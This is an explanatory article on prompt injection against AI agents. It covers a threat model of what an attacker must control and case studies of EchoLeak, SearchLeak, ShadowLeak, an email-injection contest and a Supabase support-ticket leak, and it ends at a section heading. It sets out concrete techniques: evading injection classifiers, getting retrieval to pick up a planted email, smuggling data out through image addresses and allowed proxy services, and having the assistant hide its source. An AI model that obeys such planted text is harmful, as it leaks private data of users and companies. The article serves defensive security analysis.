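# What an attacker must control to carry out a prompt injection attack on an AI agent

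## How prompt injection works and what an attacker needs

Prompt injection is an attack on software built on a large language model. An attacker writes text that the model reads and follows as if it came from someone authorized to give it instructions. If the model can only chat, the result is a wrong or embarrassing answer. An agent, which is a language model that acts through tools, can do more damage because the attacker's text can lead it to send mail, query a database or run code.

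*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent by four abilities: it takes in information from its surroundings, keeps track of state over many turns, plans and carries out sequences of actions, and changes its surroundings through tools or messages to other agents. In a typical step, the software around the model gives it the developer's instructions, the user's request and a list of tools. The model writes a call to one of the tools, such as a search of the user's inbox. The software runs the search and adds the result to the text so far, and the model continues from there. If an email in that result contains instructions, they are now in the same text as the user's request.

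A precondition of a prompt injection attack is anything that must be true before the attack can work, whether access, knowledge or an action by the victim. Preconditions vary widely. Some attacks require only the victim's email address. Others require a password to the victim's database, and a person with that password could often do the same harm without any agent.

### Instructions and data in one stream

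The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was asked to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to ignore the request and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt. A day later, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the term in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and explained that the trick mattered because developers were building products by appending customers' text to their own fixed instructions. Within days, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet about remote work, and strangers soon got it to reveal its instructions and make threats.

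Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, a careless program pastes a visitor's input into a database command, and if the visitor types a fragment of command language, the database runs it. Programmers fixed this with parameterized queries, which pass the command and the input to the database separately, so the database never runs the input as a command. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had come to think it would be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, with their current design.

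In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributed the difficulty of preventing prompt injection to how language models work. A database engine processes commands and stored values differently, so a programmer can keep them separate. A language model processes all its input the same way, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Training a model to prioritize some passages, or marking others as data, adds a distinction that the underlying mechanism does not make.

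Most current models receive text with role tags that label each passage as the developer's instructions, the user's words, the model's own reasoning or a tool's output. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models keep track of these labels. They wrapped identical text in different tags and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran it on text whose style didn't match its tag. Text that sounded like a user but arrived under a tool tag registered mostly as user text. This matters because an attacker can't change the tags but can choose how to write the text. Greater confusion also predicted more successful attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion to 70%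 where it found the most.

*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) defines the failure more exactly by holding the developer's instructions and the user's request fixed and varying only the outside text. If replacing a harmless document with a hostile one noticeably raises the chance of a forbidden action, then the outside text has an influence that nobody authorized. The same reasoning separates two kinds of defense. A warning in the prompt that the next passage is untrusted leaves the passage where the model can still follow it, so any safety depends on how the model happens to behave. Deleting the passage, or blocking the forbidden tool in ordinary code, works whether or not the model is fooled.

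### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the agent's user and types the malicious instructions, as in Goodside's translations and the attacks on the Twitter bot. In indirect prompt injection, the user is innocent, and the instructions are in content that the agent reads while serving that user. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the two in nearly these terms and assumes in both cases that the attacker can't alter the agent, the developer's instructions or the tools.

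Many people use "prompt injection" for any attempt to talk a chatbot into breaking its rules. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, prefers to call that jailbreaking, and argues that the confusion leads developers to ignore prompt injection because they assume the worst outcome is a model embarrassing its maker. The distinction also matters for access. A direct attacker already has the access that the agent gives its users, and gains something only where the agent can do more than the user is allowed to do. An indirect attacker may start with no access at all. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the indirect case as one with three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent acting for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. It calls the problem an "authority mismatch", because the source directs the agent without having the authority to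 do so.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the indirect attack in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and classified the ways to deliver it. An attacker can put text on a public page and wait for a search to retrieve it, email it to the victim, or trick users into pasting it into a chatbot. To make the text harder to spot, the attacker can hide it in an image or use a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

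The team tried such attacks on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, on the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and on mock applications they had built around OpenAI models with tools for search, email and memory. Planted text could steer the models. On Bing Chat, it also got past a safeguard that ended the session when a user typed in a jailbreak, and in most tests it continued to influence the model for the rest of the conversation. Copilot was a weaker case because the effect shrank considerably when the planted comment was inside a larger program.

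These tests covered how a model responds to injected text more than how an attacker would get the text in front of it. For Bing Chat, Greshake and colleagues put the text in pages on their own machines and opened them in Microsoft's browser with the assistant's sidebar on. This kept the attack off the public web, but it also meant they didn't have to get a stranger to visit the page. The mock applications returned prepared content and contacted no real system. They remark that the attack takes little technical skill and almost no control over the model or knowledge of it, which seems right. But the attacker does need control over something the model reads, and how hard that is to get depends on the system.

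### Five questions about any attack

Suppose that an online shop sells kitchen goods and runs an agent that handles customer reviews. The agent reads new reviews, looks up the orders behind them, posts public replies and can refund up to $50. A stranger wants the home addresses of other customers. Whether the stranger has a chance depends on the answers to five questions:

1. Where can the attacker write?
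2. What must the attacker know?
3. What triggers the reading?
4. What authority does the agent hold?
5. What outlet exists for the stolen data or the harmful action?

If an online shop publishes reviews from anybody, its review box is an attacker-accessible input, meaning a place where an outsider with no special rights can put text that an agent will read. If only buyers may post, an attacker must first open an account and buy something, but the cheapest item will do. Either way, the attacker can't change the date stamp or order number beside the review, because the shop's own software fills those in. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a toolkit for turning ordinary tests of agents into tests of injection, applies the same limit. Its attacker may change outside text that the attacker owns or controls, but none of the fields that the platform assigns.

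A reviewer has some legitimate influence over the agent, which makes it harder to say what counts as an attack. The agent should take notice of a review that complains a kettle leaks, and if the complaint is a lie, that is ordinary dishonesty, which shops faced before they had agents. Wang and colleagues base the distinction on whether the text exceeds its author's authority. Job applicants may describe their own qualifications but may not make the hiring decision, so a résumé is an injection if it instructs the agent to hire the applicant, but not if it merely boasts. They apply this test to participants, the people whose content the task depends on. Bystanders, whose text the agent merely comes across, have no role in the task, so any attempt by them to redirect the agent counts as an attack. For example, a biller who raises the amount on their own bill stays within their authority, but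 an unrelated email that gets the agent to pay the same higher amount is an attack.

The stranger may need little knowledge beyond a guess that an agent reads the reviews, though it would help to know which tools the agent has and how the shop's owner usually words requests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) treats access to the model and knowledge of the user's task as independent. A white-box attacker, who has the model's internal parameters, may not know what the user will ask, while a black-box attacker, who sees only outputs, may know the task exactly. Neither kind of knowledge gives an attacker write access to anything. Wang and colleagues give their test attacker full knowledge of the agent, its model and its defenses, but still let the attacker control only the same few pieces of text.

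The trigger is the event that makes the agent read the planted text. If the shop runs the agent on all new reviews every night, the stranger only has to wait. The attack is then zero-click, meaning the victim doesn't have to do anything beyond using the agent as usual. If the agent reads reviews only when the owner asks about a product, it might not read a review of a slow-selling garlic press for months.

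The stranger wants to use the agent's authority, which covers every order in the shop. The outlet is the public reply. If the agent puts an address in it, the stranger can read the address on the product page. If an employee had to approve each reply before it was posted, the address would get out only if the employee missed it. To steal money, the stranger would use the refund tool as the outlet, and no data would have to leave the shop.

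An attacker's added power is the difference between what they could do before the attack and what they can do through the agent afterward. Before the attack, the stranger could only post a review; afterward, they could obtain other people's addresses. If the shop's database administrator planted the same text in the same review, the model would fail in the same way and reveal the same address, but the administrator could already have looked it up. A test that records only whether the model obeyed would give both attacks the same score.

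### Borrowed authority

Security engineers called this gain the confused deputy problem long before language models. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could run a compiler (a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute) and name a file to receive its debugging output. The company had given the compiler permission to write to the directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held the billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

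The user needed only the right to run the compiler and the name of one file. The compiler supplied everything else, because it held authority from both the user and the company and couldn't keep the two separate. A confused deputy is a program tricked this way into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy found nothing wrong with the code until the company added the permission. He proposed replacing file names with "capabilities", references that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it, so that users could pass on only the rights they had.

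That remedy works because each write the compiler makes has a definite origin. An agent's next action does not, because it depends on all the text the agent is given, the user's words and the stranger's together. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to assume the worst case, that anyone who can write to the agent can use its tools directly. The same post cites a simple rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the shop's agent could not open other customers' orders while processing a stranger's review. It could still answer the review, but it could not compare the complaint with similar orders, which may be part of why the shop wanted an agent.

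Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quicker test, meant for people who connect tools to an agent themselves. An agent is open to data theft when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The outside channel is easy to overlook. An agent can send data out by email, but also by fetching a web address, loading an image, or showing the user a link to click, because the address can contain stolen text. Willison lists well over a dozen products in which researchers had found such holes since 2023, and notes that vendors usually fixed them by blocking the outside channel, which left the model as susceptible to injected instructions as before.

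The shop's agent has all three properties. Without access to orders, it couldn't leak the addresses, but the stranger could still try for a refund, which involves no private data. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a similar warning from Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security project OWASP. Fogel described the trifecta as a helpful rule of thumb, along with a related rule from Meta that allows an agent at most two of the three properties in a session without human approval, but added that researchers had already shown attacks that work with only two. The trifecta also doesn't account for who can supply the untrusted content, which could be anyone on the internet or only a few employees.

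### Degrees of access

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by the US non-profit FIRST, is the usual standard for describing what an attack requires. It rates software flaws from 0 to 10, and two of its metrics cover preconditions. "Privileges required" records the rights an attacker must hold before the attack: "none" means no authorized access, "low" means the basic rights of an ordinary user, and "high" means significant control over the vulnerable system, such as an administrator has. "User interaction" records whether someone other than the attacker must take part. Version 3.1 records this as yes or no, while version 4, according to Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*, divides participation into passive and active.

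FIRST gives analysts two instructions that matter for agents. They should assume the attacker already knows the target's weaknesses well, so the second of the five questions hardly affects the score. They should also count as impact only what the attacker gains. If an attack requires read access and yields write access, the analyst scores only the write access, which is the power the attack adds.

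The metrics for user interaction and required privileges don't fit prompt injection perfectly. On a strict reading, someone who triggers an attack by asking a shop's agent about kettles has taken part in it, so user interaction is required, even though security researchers would call the attack zero-click. A website's owner has full rights on the site but none on the victim's system, so an analyst would normally enter "none" for privileges, the same value as for a person who can only fill in a form. Ranking access in finer levels helps distinguish these attackers.

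| Attacker | What the attacker can write | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous outsider | Forms, emails and comments open to anyone | A review posted without an account |
| Registered user | Content under the attacker's own account | A review posted after a purchase |
| Low-ranking employee | Internal tickets, shared documents, team chat | A note in the returns log |
| Site owner | Every part of a page, including parts that visitors don't see | A manufacturer's page that the agent consults |
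| Software supplier | Code, extensions or tool descriptions that the victim installs | The plug-in that displays reviews |
| Administrator | The database, and the agent's own settings and instructions | The shop's whole system |

Going down the table, each row generally describes fewer people, with control over more of what the agent reads or runs. The site owner's place is the least certain because it depends on which website the attack needs. An attack that works from any website belongs near the top, since anyone can rent a domain name for a few dollars, but one that needs the manufacturer's own page can only be carried out by the manufacturer or someone who breaks into its site. Every row from the site owner down counts as privileged access, meaning rights that an ordinary outsider lacks, and so does the employee's place inside the company.

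The order is based on the attacker's access, not on the harm an attack can do. An anonymous review that makes an agent leak a thousand addresses is worse than an administrator's injection that rewords a reply. Harm depends on what the agent is allowed to do and where it can send information, and these are the same no matter who writes the injected text.

Chu's survey offers a check on this scheme because it describes attackers along its own four dimensions: position, knowledge, goal and persistence. In the position dimension, an external attacker can only place content where the agent may find it, a semi-trusted attacker has legitimate but limited access, and a supply-chain attacker can compromise the models, tools or frameworks that the victim builds on. By position, the site owner is external and ranks below the employee, whereas the table ranks the site owner higher. Chu also warns that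 the people around an agent can't be ranked on a single scale, because a malicious operator and a malicious supplier create different vulnerabilities and call for different controls. The table's middle rows are therefore best not read as a strict ranking.

The knowledge category closely matches the second question and includes a "gray-box" value for attackers who know how the system fits together but lack the model's parameters. The goal category (stealing data, altering behavior or stopping the service) helps when looking for outlets, since an attacker who only wants the shop's agent to stall doesn't need an outlet for data.

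The third question, about what makes the agent read the planted text, has to cover later readings as well as the first. On persistence, Chu separates attacks that do their harm at once from those that take effect later in the session, or in another session, after the agent has copied something into its long-term memory. If the shop's agent keeps notes on its customers, a review posted in March could affect it in June, weeks after the shop deleted the review. Chu's four dimensions all describe the attacker, so they leave out the trigger, authority and outlet, which belong to the victim's system. The same review from the same stranger is a nuisance if the shop's agent can only draft replies, but a serious problem if it can open every order.

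## EchoLeak, an attack that needed only an email

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Until Microsoft fixed it in May 2025, an outsider with no account at a company could obtain internal data by sending one email to one employee, who didn't have to open it. Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, found the flaw in January 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) is a later academic case study based on published material. Reddy and Gujral did not reproduce the attack.

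### From the inbox to the attacker's server

Copilot answers questions by retrieval-augmented generation. When an employee asks a question, the software searches the employee's mailbox, files, internal sites and chat history for relevant passages, and gives them to a language model with the question. The model writes its answer from both. A stranger's email is part of the mailbox, so Copilot searched it too.

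Microsoft had installed a classifier, a program trained to recognize injected instructions and keep them from the model. Aim's team got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning Copilot or AI. Office emails often contain requests to find or compile something, so a classifier that blocked them all would make the assistant useless for email. Ravia adds that classifiers need good collections of real injections for training, and these are scarce.

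Next, Copilot's search had to retrieve the email. The team didn't know how the search worked, but assumed a common design in which the software represents each passage as a point, with passages of similar meaning close together, and retrieves the points nearest to the user's question. A short email would occupy one point and match few questions. An attacker could research the victim and guess what they were likely to ask, but Ravia expected this to work poorly. The team instead wrote a long email that the software would split into pieces, each claiming to cover a different workplace subject and carrying the same instructions. In the demonstration, Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no success rate.

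The model now had the employee's question, the company's internal passages and the stranger's instructions in a single stream of text. The instructions were to put the most sensitive information in that stream into a web address. None of Copilot's defenses compared the source of an instruction with the source of the data it referred to. Ravia calls this failure an "LLM scope violation" and describes it in terms that match Hardy's confused deputy. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, doubts that the pattern is new enough to need a name.

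The attack could expose whatever was in the model's context at that moment: the conversation so far, the material Copilot had fetched, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organization. This was only part of what the employee could read, so the exposure depended on what the employee had asked. A question about the leave policy in a new conversation might have exposed little more than the policy, while a question about a planned acquisition could have exposed the plan.

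Getting the data out took the most work. Copilot can't send email on its own, as Reddy and Gujral note, so the team had it write a link to the attacker's server with the stolen text inside the address. Microsoft had expected this, so Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers. But the filter recognized only the usual link notation, and a less common one got through. At this point the attack worked if the employee clicked the link.

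To avoid the click, the team replaced the link with an image, which a browser loads automatically, contacting the server as it does so. The link filter had the same gap for images. The browser still blocked the image because Copilot's page had a content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load material. The list didn't include the attacker's server, but it did include many Microsoft services, some of which would fetch another web address on request. The team first found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but it required the employee to accept an invitation to a site they had never heard of. A similar service in Teams worked without any action by the employee. The browser contacted Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server and passed on the stolen text.

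Copilot normally tells users which documents it drew on. The email asked its "recipient" not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left the email out of its answer. An employee might have noticed a broken image without suspecting an attack.

The same injected email therefore supported three attacks, which differed only in how the data got out. One required the victim to click a link, another to accept an invitation, and the third required nothing unusual. An assessment of how much a victim must do should cover the whole chain, because an injection that seems to need a click may stop needing one when somebody finds a better way to get the data out.

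### What the attacker brought and what Copilot supplied

The attacker needed an employee's email address that accepted outside mail, a message that would get past ordinary spam filters, and a server to receive the stolen data. The message could come from any address, so the attacker belongs among the anonymous outsiders.

Knowledge of how Copilot functioned was harder to get. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that the team spent about three months working it out. But an attacker would have to do this work only once, because the finished email contained nothing specific to one company. The attacker could have sent the same text to employees of any organization that used Copilot with similar settings.

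Copilot already had the other features the attack needed. It searched outside mail together with internal files, it could read whatever the employee could read, and its page loaded images from addresses that the model had written. These are the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, and the attack would have failed without any one of them. The attack gave the outsider much more power, because only employees could use Copilot. Before the attack, the outsider could send mail to the company but could not query its data.

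Copilot searched outside mail by default, and companies may have been able to change that. Ravia's report states that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. But Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, a shorter page of answers for worried customers, attributes the exposure to Copilot's default configuration and says organizations could set Copilot to ignore external emails. If the shorter page is right, organizations that had already done so were safe from this version of the attack. Reddy and Gujral recommend excluding outside sources by default, so that an assistant uses them only when the user asks. They accept that such an assistant might miss relevant information. That would be a considerable loss for people whose job is dealing with customers or suppliers.

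### Whether it was zero-click

Ravia calls EchoLeak the first known zero-click AI vulnerability, but the email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question that matched one of the email's topics. Goldman, citing Gruss, reports instead that Copilot scans users' emails in the background, which would make a question unnecessary. Ravia's technical report describes retrieval only in response to a user's query, and Reddy and Gujral assume that the victim uses Copilot at least occasionally. On their account, an employee who never used Copilot was safe from this attack.

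The label is still fair, because Copilot is meant to be asked questions, and being careful with links and attachments would not have protected a user who asked one. Microsoft evidently agreed, since the official record, reproduced in Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and lists user interaction as not required.

Even so, the attacker had to wait for the user to ask Copilot a question. Gruss compared EchoLeak to zero-click attacks on mobile phones, but some of those take effect as soon as a message arrives. EchoLeak's attacker couldn't choose when the theft would happen or which documents would be in the model's context at the time. That made the attack an unreliable way to steal a particular file from a particular person, though an attacker who targeted a thousand daily Copilot users could expect to get something.

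### The repair, and the same weakness again

Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw, which Gruss considered very slow. It attempted a repair in April 2025, found further problems in May, and then completed the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The details became public on June 11. EchoLeak was demonstrated on a real product but has no known victims. A Microsoft spokesperson told Goldman that Aim had reported the issue "before our customers were impacted", and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Both assurances come from the company responsible for the product, though it was well placed to check because the zero-click version sent stolen data through its own Teams service.

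On December 3, 2026, the same research group, now part of Cato Networks, published three more attacks on Copilot that begin with an email. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as zero-click chains that turn emails into data theft. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the email again waits unopened until the user makes a normal request. The stolen data then leaves through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code, which gets past a documented block on outgoing traffic. Microsoft patched the three between September 17 and November 15, and Cato knew of no real attacks. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made."

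*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email with visually hidden instructions led the agent to find sensitive messages, add them to an attacker's web address, and visit that address. The visit came from the service's servers, so the theft might leave no trace in the user's browser or their company's monitoring. The researchers who found ShadowLeak reported that it succeeded in every one of their repeated tests.

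### SearchLeak, which needed a click

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes another flaw in Copilot, in its enterprise search page. An attacker could send the victim a link by email, chat or any other channel. The link led to Microsoft's real website, so tools that look for suspicious domains let it pass, but it also contained text for the search box. The victim only had to click the link for Copilot to follow that text as instructions.

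EchoLeak doesn't fit neatly into either kind of injection. The user was innocent, as in indirect injection, but the attacker's words reached Copilot as if the user had typed them. Telling Copilot to ignore outside mail would not have helped, because the attack didn't depend on Copilot reading any.

The data again left through an image. As a safeguard, Microsoft wrapped Copilot's answer in a format that browsers display as plain text, but only once the answer was complete, so the browser loaded the image while the answer was still appearing. The content security policy failed much as it had before. It allowed requests to Bing, whose image search would fetch any address it received.

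SearchLeak was harder to carry out than EchoLeak because someone had to be tricked into clicking a link. However, the attacker chose the timing and what Copilot searched for, within everything the victim could read. In Varonis' demonstration, Copilot found an email and leaked its subject line, which is enough to steal a login code if the code is in the subject. Based on Copilot's permissions, Varonis says the attack could also expose salary data and acquisition plans.

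Microsoft fixed SearchLeak as CVE-2026-42824. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* reports that Microsoft scored it 6.5 out of 10, citing the click as a mitigating factor, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 because it judged that no user interaction was needed. Microsoft's assessment fits Varonis' account better, since nothing happens until the victim clicks.

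### A contest in which attackers could only send email

EchoLeak is one success by a team with months to prepare, so it doesn't show how often such emails work. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a public contest, described in *LLMail-Inject*, that provides some figures. Contestants attacked a simulated email assistant and controlled only the subject and body of one email. A simulated user then made a fixed request. In two of the four scenarios, the user asked for a summary of the latest two or ten emails, which always included the attacker's. In the other two, the user asked about a named project or a budget, and a search picked the ten most relevant emails.

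A winning email had to get past any detector and make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. In the hardest scenario, the message had to include a profit forecast from another email in the mailbox. Contestants couldn't see the assistant's replies or the exact names of its tools. But the organizers told them which defenses they faced and how the search worked, reported which objectives each submission had met, and didn't penalize failed attempts.

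The main phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and tested two fairly small models, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. With a second phase that spring, the contest drew 839 participants and 461,640 submissions. Of about 371,000 submissions in the main phase, 362,000 reached the model, and 180,000 of these escaped detection. Of the undetected emails, 7,200 led the assistant to use its mail tool, and 3,000, less than 1% of all main-phase submissions, got it to send the right message to the right address.

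About 12% of the emails that the detectors caught produced exactly the tool call the attacker wanted, compared with under 2% of those that escaped detection. Blunt commands influence a model but are easy to recognize. EchoLeak's email had to pass for office mail and still control the model, though emails that subtle often have no effect on the model at all.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also counted how many teams eventually beat each defense. The success rates below are for the hardest scenario with GPT-4o-mini. The attempt counts are averages over all four scenarios and include only teams that succeeded.

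| Defense | How it works | Teams that succeeded | Submissions before first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Looks for injected instructions in the email's wording | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text and tells the model not to obey it | 53% | Not given |
| TaskTracker | Checks the model's internal activity for a change of task | 44% | 159 |
| LLM judge | Asks a language model to flag injections | 32% | 506 |
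| All together | Requires an attack to beat every defense at once | 17% | Not given |

The text classifier, a Microsoft product in real use, was the weakest defense in the competition. Microsoft's classifier was also the first defense to fail in EchoLeak. One winning email read like a note from a stressed colleague who needed a confirmation sent and offered pizza and beer in return. When the organizers later reran the detectors on main-phase attacks that had triggered the mail tool, the classifier caught 60% and the LLM judge 99%.

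The share of teams that succeeded is a better guide to a persistent attacker's chances than the share of submissions that did, because most submissions were drafts and a team needed only one that worked. A finished attack can be very reliable, as ShadowLeak's perfect record in testing suggests. A real outsider wouldn't get the organizers' feedback, but could subscribe to the same product and practice on their own mailbox, so the victim would receive only the final version.

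The contest was easier than EchoLeak in two other ways. Contestants knew what the user would ask, which helps explain why 98% of submissions reached the model. They could also send data out through the assistant's mail tool, whereas Aim's team had to get it past a link filter and a content security policy. The results are therefore mainly evidence about whether an email can escape detection and redirect the model once an assistant has retrieved it.

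Stronger defenses made a clear difference in the second phase, when the organizers updated the detectors, added warnings to the assistant's instructions, and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. No submission then beat the full set of defenses on GPT-4o-mini. The organizers made all these changes at once, so they can't tell how much each contributed. The second phase also left out the two scenarios with a search.

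The organizers also replayed attacks from the contest, unchanged, on other models. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o and 23% against GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. In a separate test, the organizers had GPT-5.4 write 500 new emails based on the techniques that had worked, and 10 of them (2%) succeeded against GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 wrote these without learning from any failures, so a contestant with several hundred attempts would probably have done better.

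## Support tickets and web forms read by privileged agents

Besides email, a stranger can put text in front of a company's agent through the company's support and sales-enquiry forms. A database stores whatever people type in these forms for employees to read later. If an employee has an agent read the entries, the agent usually works with that employee's access or more, while the person who filled in the form may be able to see only their own entry. An attacker who writes in the form is trying to exploit this difference in access.

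### The Supabase demonstration

Supabase hosts databases for people who build websites and apps. In mid-2025, the AI security company General Analysis used an example support system to demonstrate how a customer of such an app could obtain secret keys from its database by filing a support ticket. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes the core of the company's report, and Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* explains what each party could do.

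Two of the database's tables held the support tickets and the messages in them, according to the software maker Tansive. A third held integration tokens, which are keys that let the app log in to other services. Supabase databases can limit access through row-level security, a set of rules that decide which rows of a table each role may read or change. The demonstration involved three roles:

| Who | Role in the database | What the role allowed |
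|---|---|---|
| Customer (the attacker) | "anon" | Creating their own ticket and messages |
| Support worker | "support" | Reading and answering tickets, with no access to sensitive tables |
| Developer's coding agent | "service_role" | Reading and changing every table, because this role bypasses row-level security |

The agent was the AI assistant built into Cursor, a code editor. The developer had linked it to the database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools and data. The link used the "service_role" key, which Supabase warns developers in its documentation never to expose to customers.

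The attacker filed a ticket with instructions for the agent to read the table of tokens and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. Nothing happened until the developer asked Cursor to show the latest open ticket. The agent loaded the layout of the database and fetched the ticket's messages, including the attacker's. The model then wrote one database command to read every row of the token table and another to insert those rows into the ticket. The database ran both because "service_role" had permission to do both. The attacker refreshed the ticket page and read the tokens.

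The attacker never gained any rights beyond writing in their own ticket and reading the replies. If they had queried the token table themselves, row-level security would have stopped them. Pomerium notes that the agent violated no database permission and describes the attack as a classic confused deputy. The attack closely resembles the case of Hardy's compiler. The access to the tokens came entirely from the key that the developer had given the agent. If a support worker had connected the agent under the "support" role, the ticket might still have fooled the model, but the database would have refused the command to read the tokens.

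The data also left through the ticket. Aim's team had needed considerable ingenuity to get data out of Copilot, but a support ticket is designed to send the customer whatever the company's side writes in it. If an agent can write to tickets, an attacker can therefore use the same ticket to deliver instructions and receive data.

General Analysis' attacker needed some knowledge of the target. The attacker addressed the message to Cursor and named the token table, and Tansive describes an attacker who knew that the staff used Cursor with elevated rights. An ordinary customer would not know these things but could guess them. Because the agent loaded the database's layout, a message that only described the kind of table might have worked without the name. A wrong guess would carry little risk, except that a support worker might read the ticket and wonder about it.

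The developer may also have had to approve the agent's commands. Supabase pointed out in its reply to the demonstration that Cursor and most similar programs have the user approve each use of a tool. With that setting on, this would have meant approving one command that read the secret keys and another that copied them into a customer's ticket, so the attack is zero-click only if the user has turned approval off. A developer who read the commands would probably have refused, but Supabase expects people to tire of reading them and warns that part of a command may be off the screen.

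### Supabase's reply

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*, published on September 16, 2025, disputed part of the criticism and accepted the rest. The company said there had been no reported case of a customer losing data through MCP. It also denied that MCP bypasses row-level security, saying the rules "remain fully enforced", although an MCP server may operate with higher privileges, as it did in the demonstration. Supabase said it had never hosted an MCP server, only published the code for others to run, and that the same danger exists wherever a language model can query private data.

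The point about row-level security is correct, so the database had no bug to fix. But row-level security offers little protection in practice, because its rules exempt the role the agent was using. The absence of reported leaks is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the malicious commands arrive under a valid key from a developer's own machine, and a small company that doesn't log its agent's queries might never learn of them.

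Supabase acknowledged that its own safeguards reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. Its engineers had wrapped query results in warnings that told the model not to follow commands inside them, tested the warnings on weaker models, and experimented with classifiers. The company's main advice was never to connect an agent directly to production data, meaning the database that the live app and its customers use. It recommended connecting agents to a development copy, or to data with the identifying details removed. This would remove most of what the attack needs, since a development database normally contains no new tickets from strangers and no keys worth stealing.

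For developers who connect an agent to live data anyway, the reply recommends keeping manual approval on, limiting which tools the agent can use, and logging its queries. Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only mode, and Willison notes that this would have blocked this route for leaking the tokens, because the agent could not have written to the ticket. But he still considers a read-only connection an enormous risk, and Supabase calls prompt injection the main concern even in that mode. A read-only agent can still fetch the tokens, and it could leak them through a tool that reaches the web if the developer has given it one.

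### How unusual the setup was

Supabase's reply to the demonstration accepts that an agent with unrestricted access to a live database, reading messages from strangers, is "the new reality" among vibe coders, people who build software mainly by telling an AI what they want. Its writer at first wanted to object that few people would make such a mistake. Vibe coders work on the production database because they don't keep a separate copy for development. Those building an app alone also have no security team to reject the configuration.

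Supabase's concession carries some weight, even without figures, because the company can see how its customers work and had good reason to call the setup rare. But the concession covers only some of the conditions the attack requires. Connecting an agent to a live database appears to be ordinary practice among solo developers. It is very likely also common for that database to contain strangers' text, since almost every app stores something its users typed. A display name or product comment could carry instructions just as a ticket could. It is less clear how many of these developers also turn off approval, let the agent write where an outsider can read, and ask it to look at the record containing the attacker's instructions.

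The pattern extends beyond Supabase and beyond amateurs. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, the firm Zenity presented several attacks, including one on Cursor connected to Jira, a program many software companies use to track their work. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports that manipulated Jira tickets led Cursor to reveal secret keys.

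Supabase planned to narrow the gap in rights by letting developers give agents more limited keys and by offering an MCP server that follows an app's existing row-level rules. With that server, an agent's access would depend on the role it used, as a person's does. Supabase now hosts an MCP server, but Scalekit, which sells another way to connect agents to Supabase, reports that the server has no fine-grained permissions yet and that a connected app gets write access to everything.

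### ForcedLeak and the public sales form

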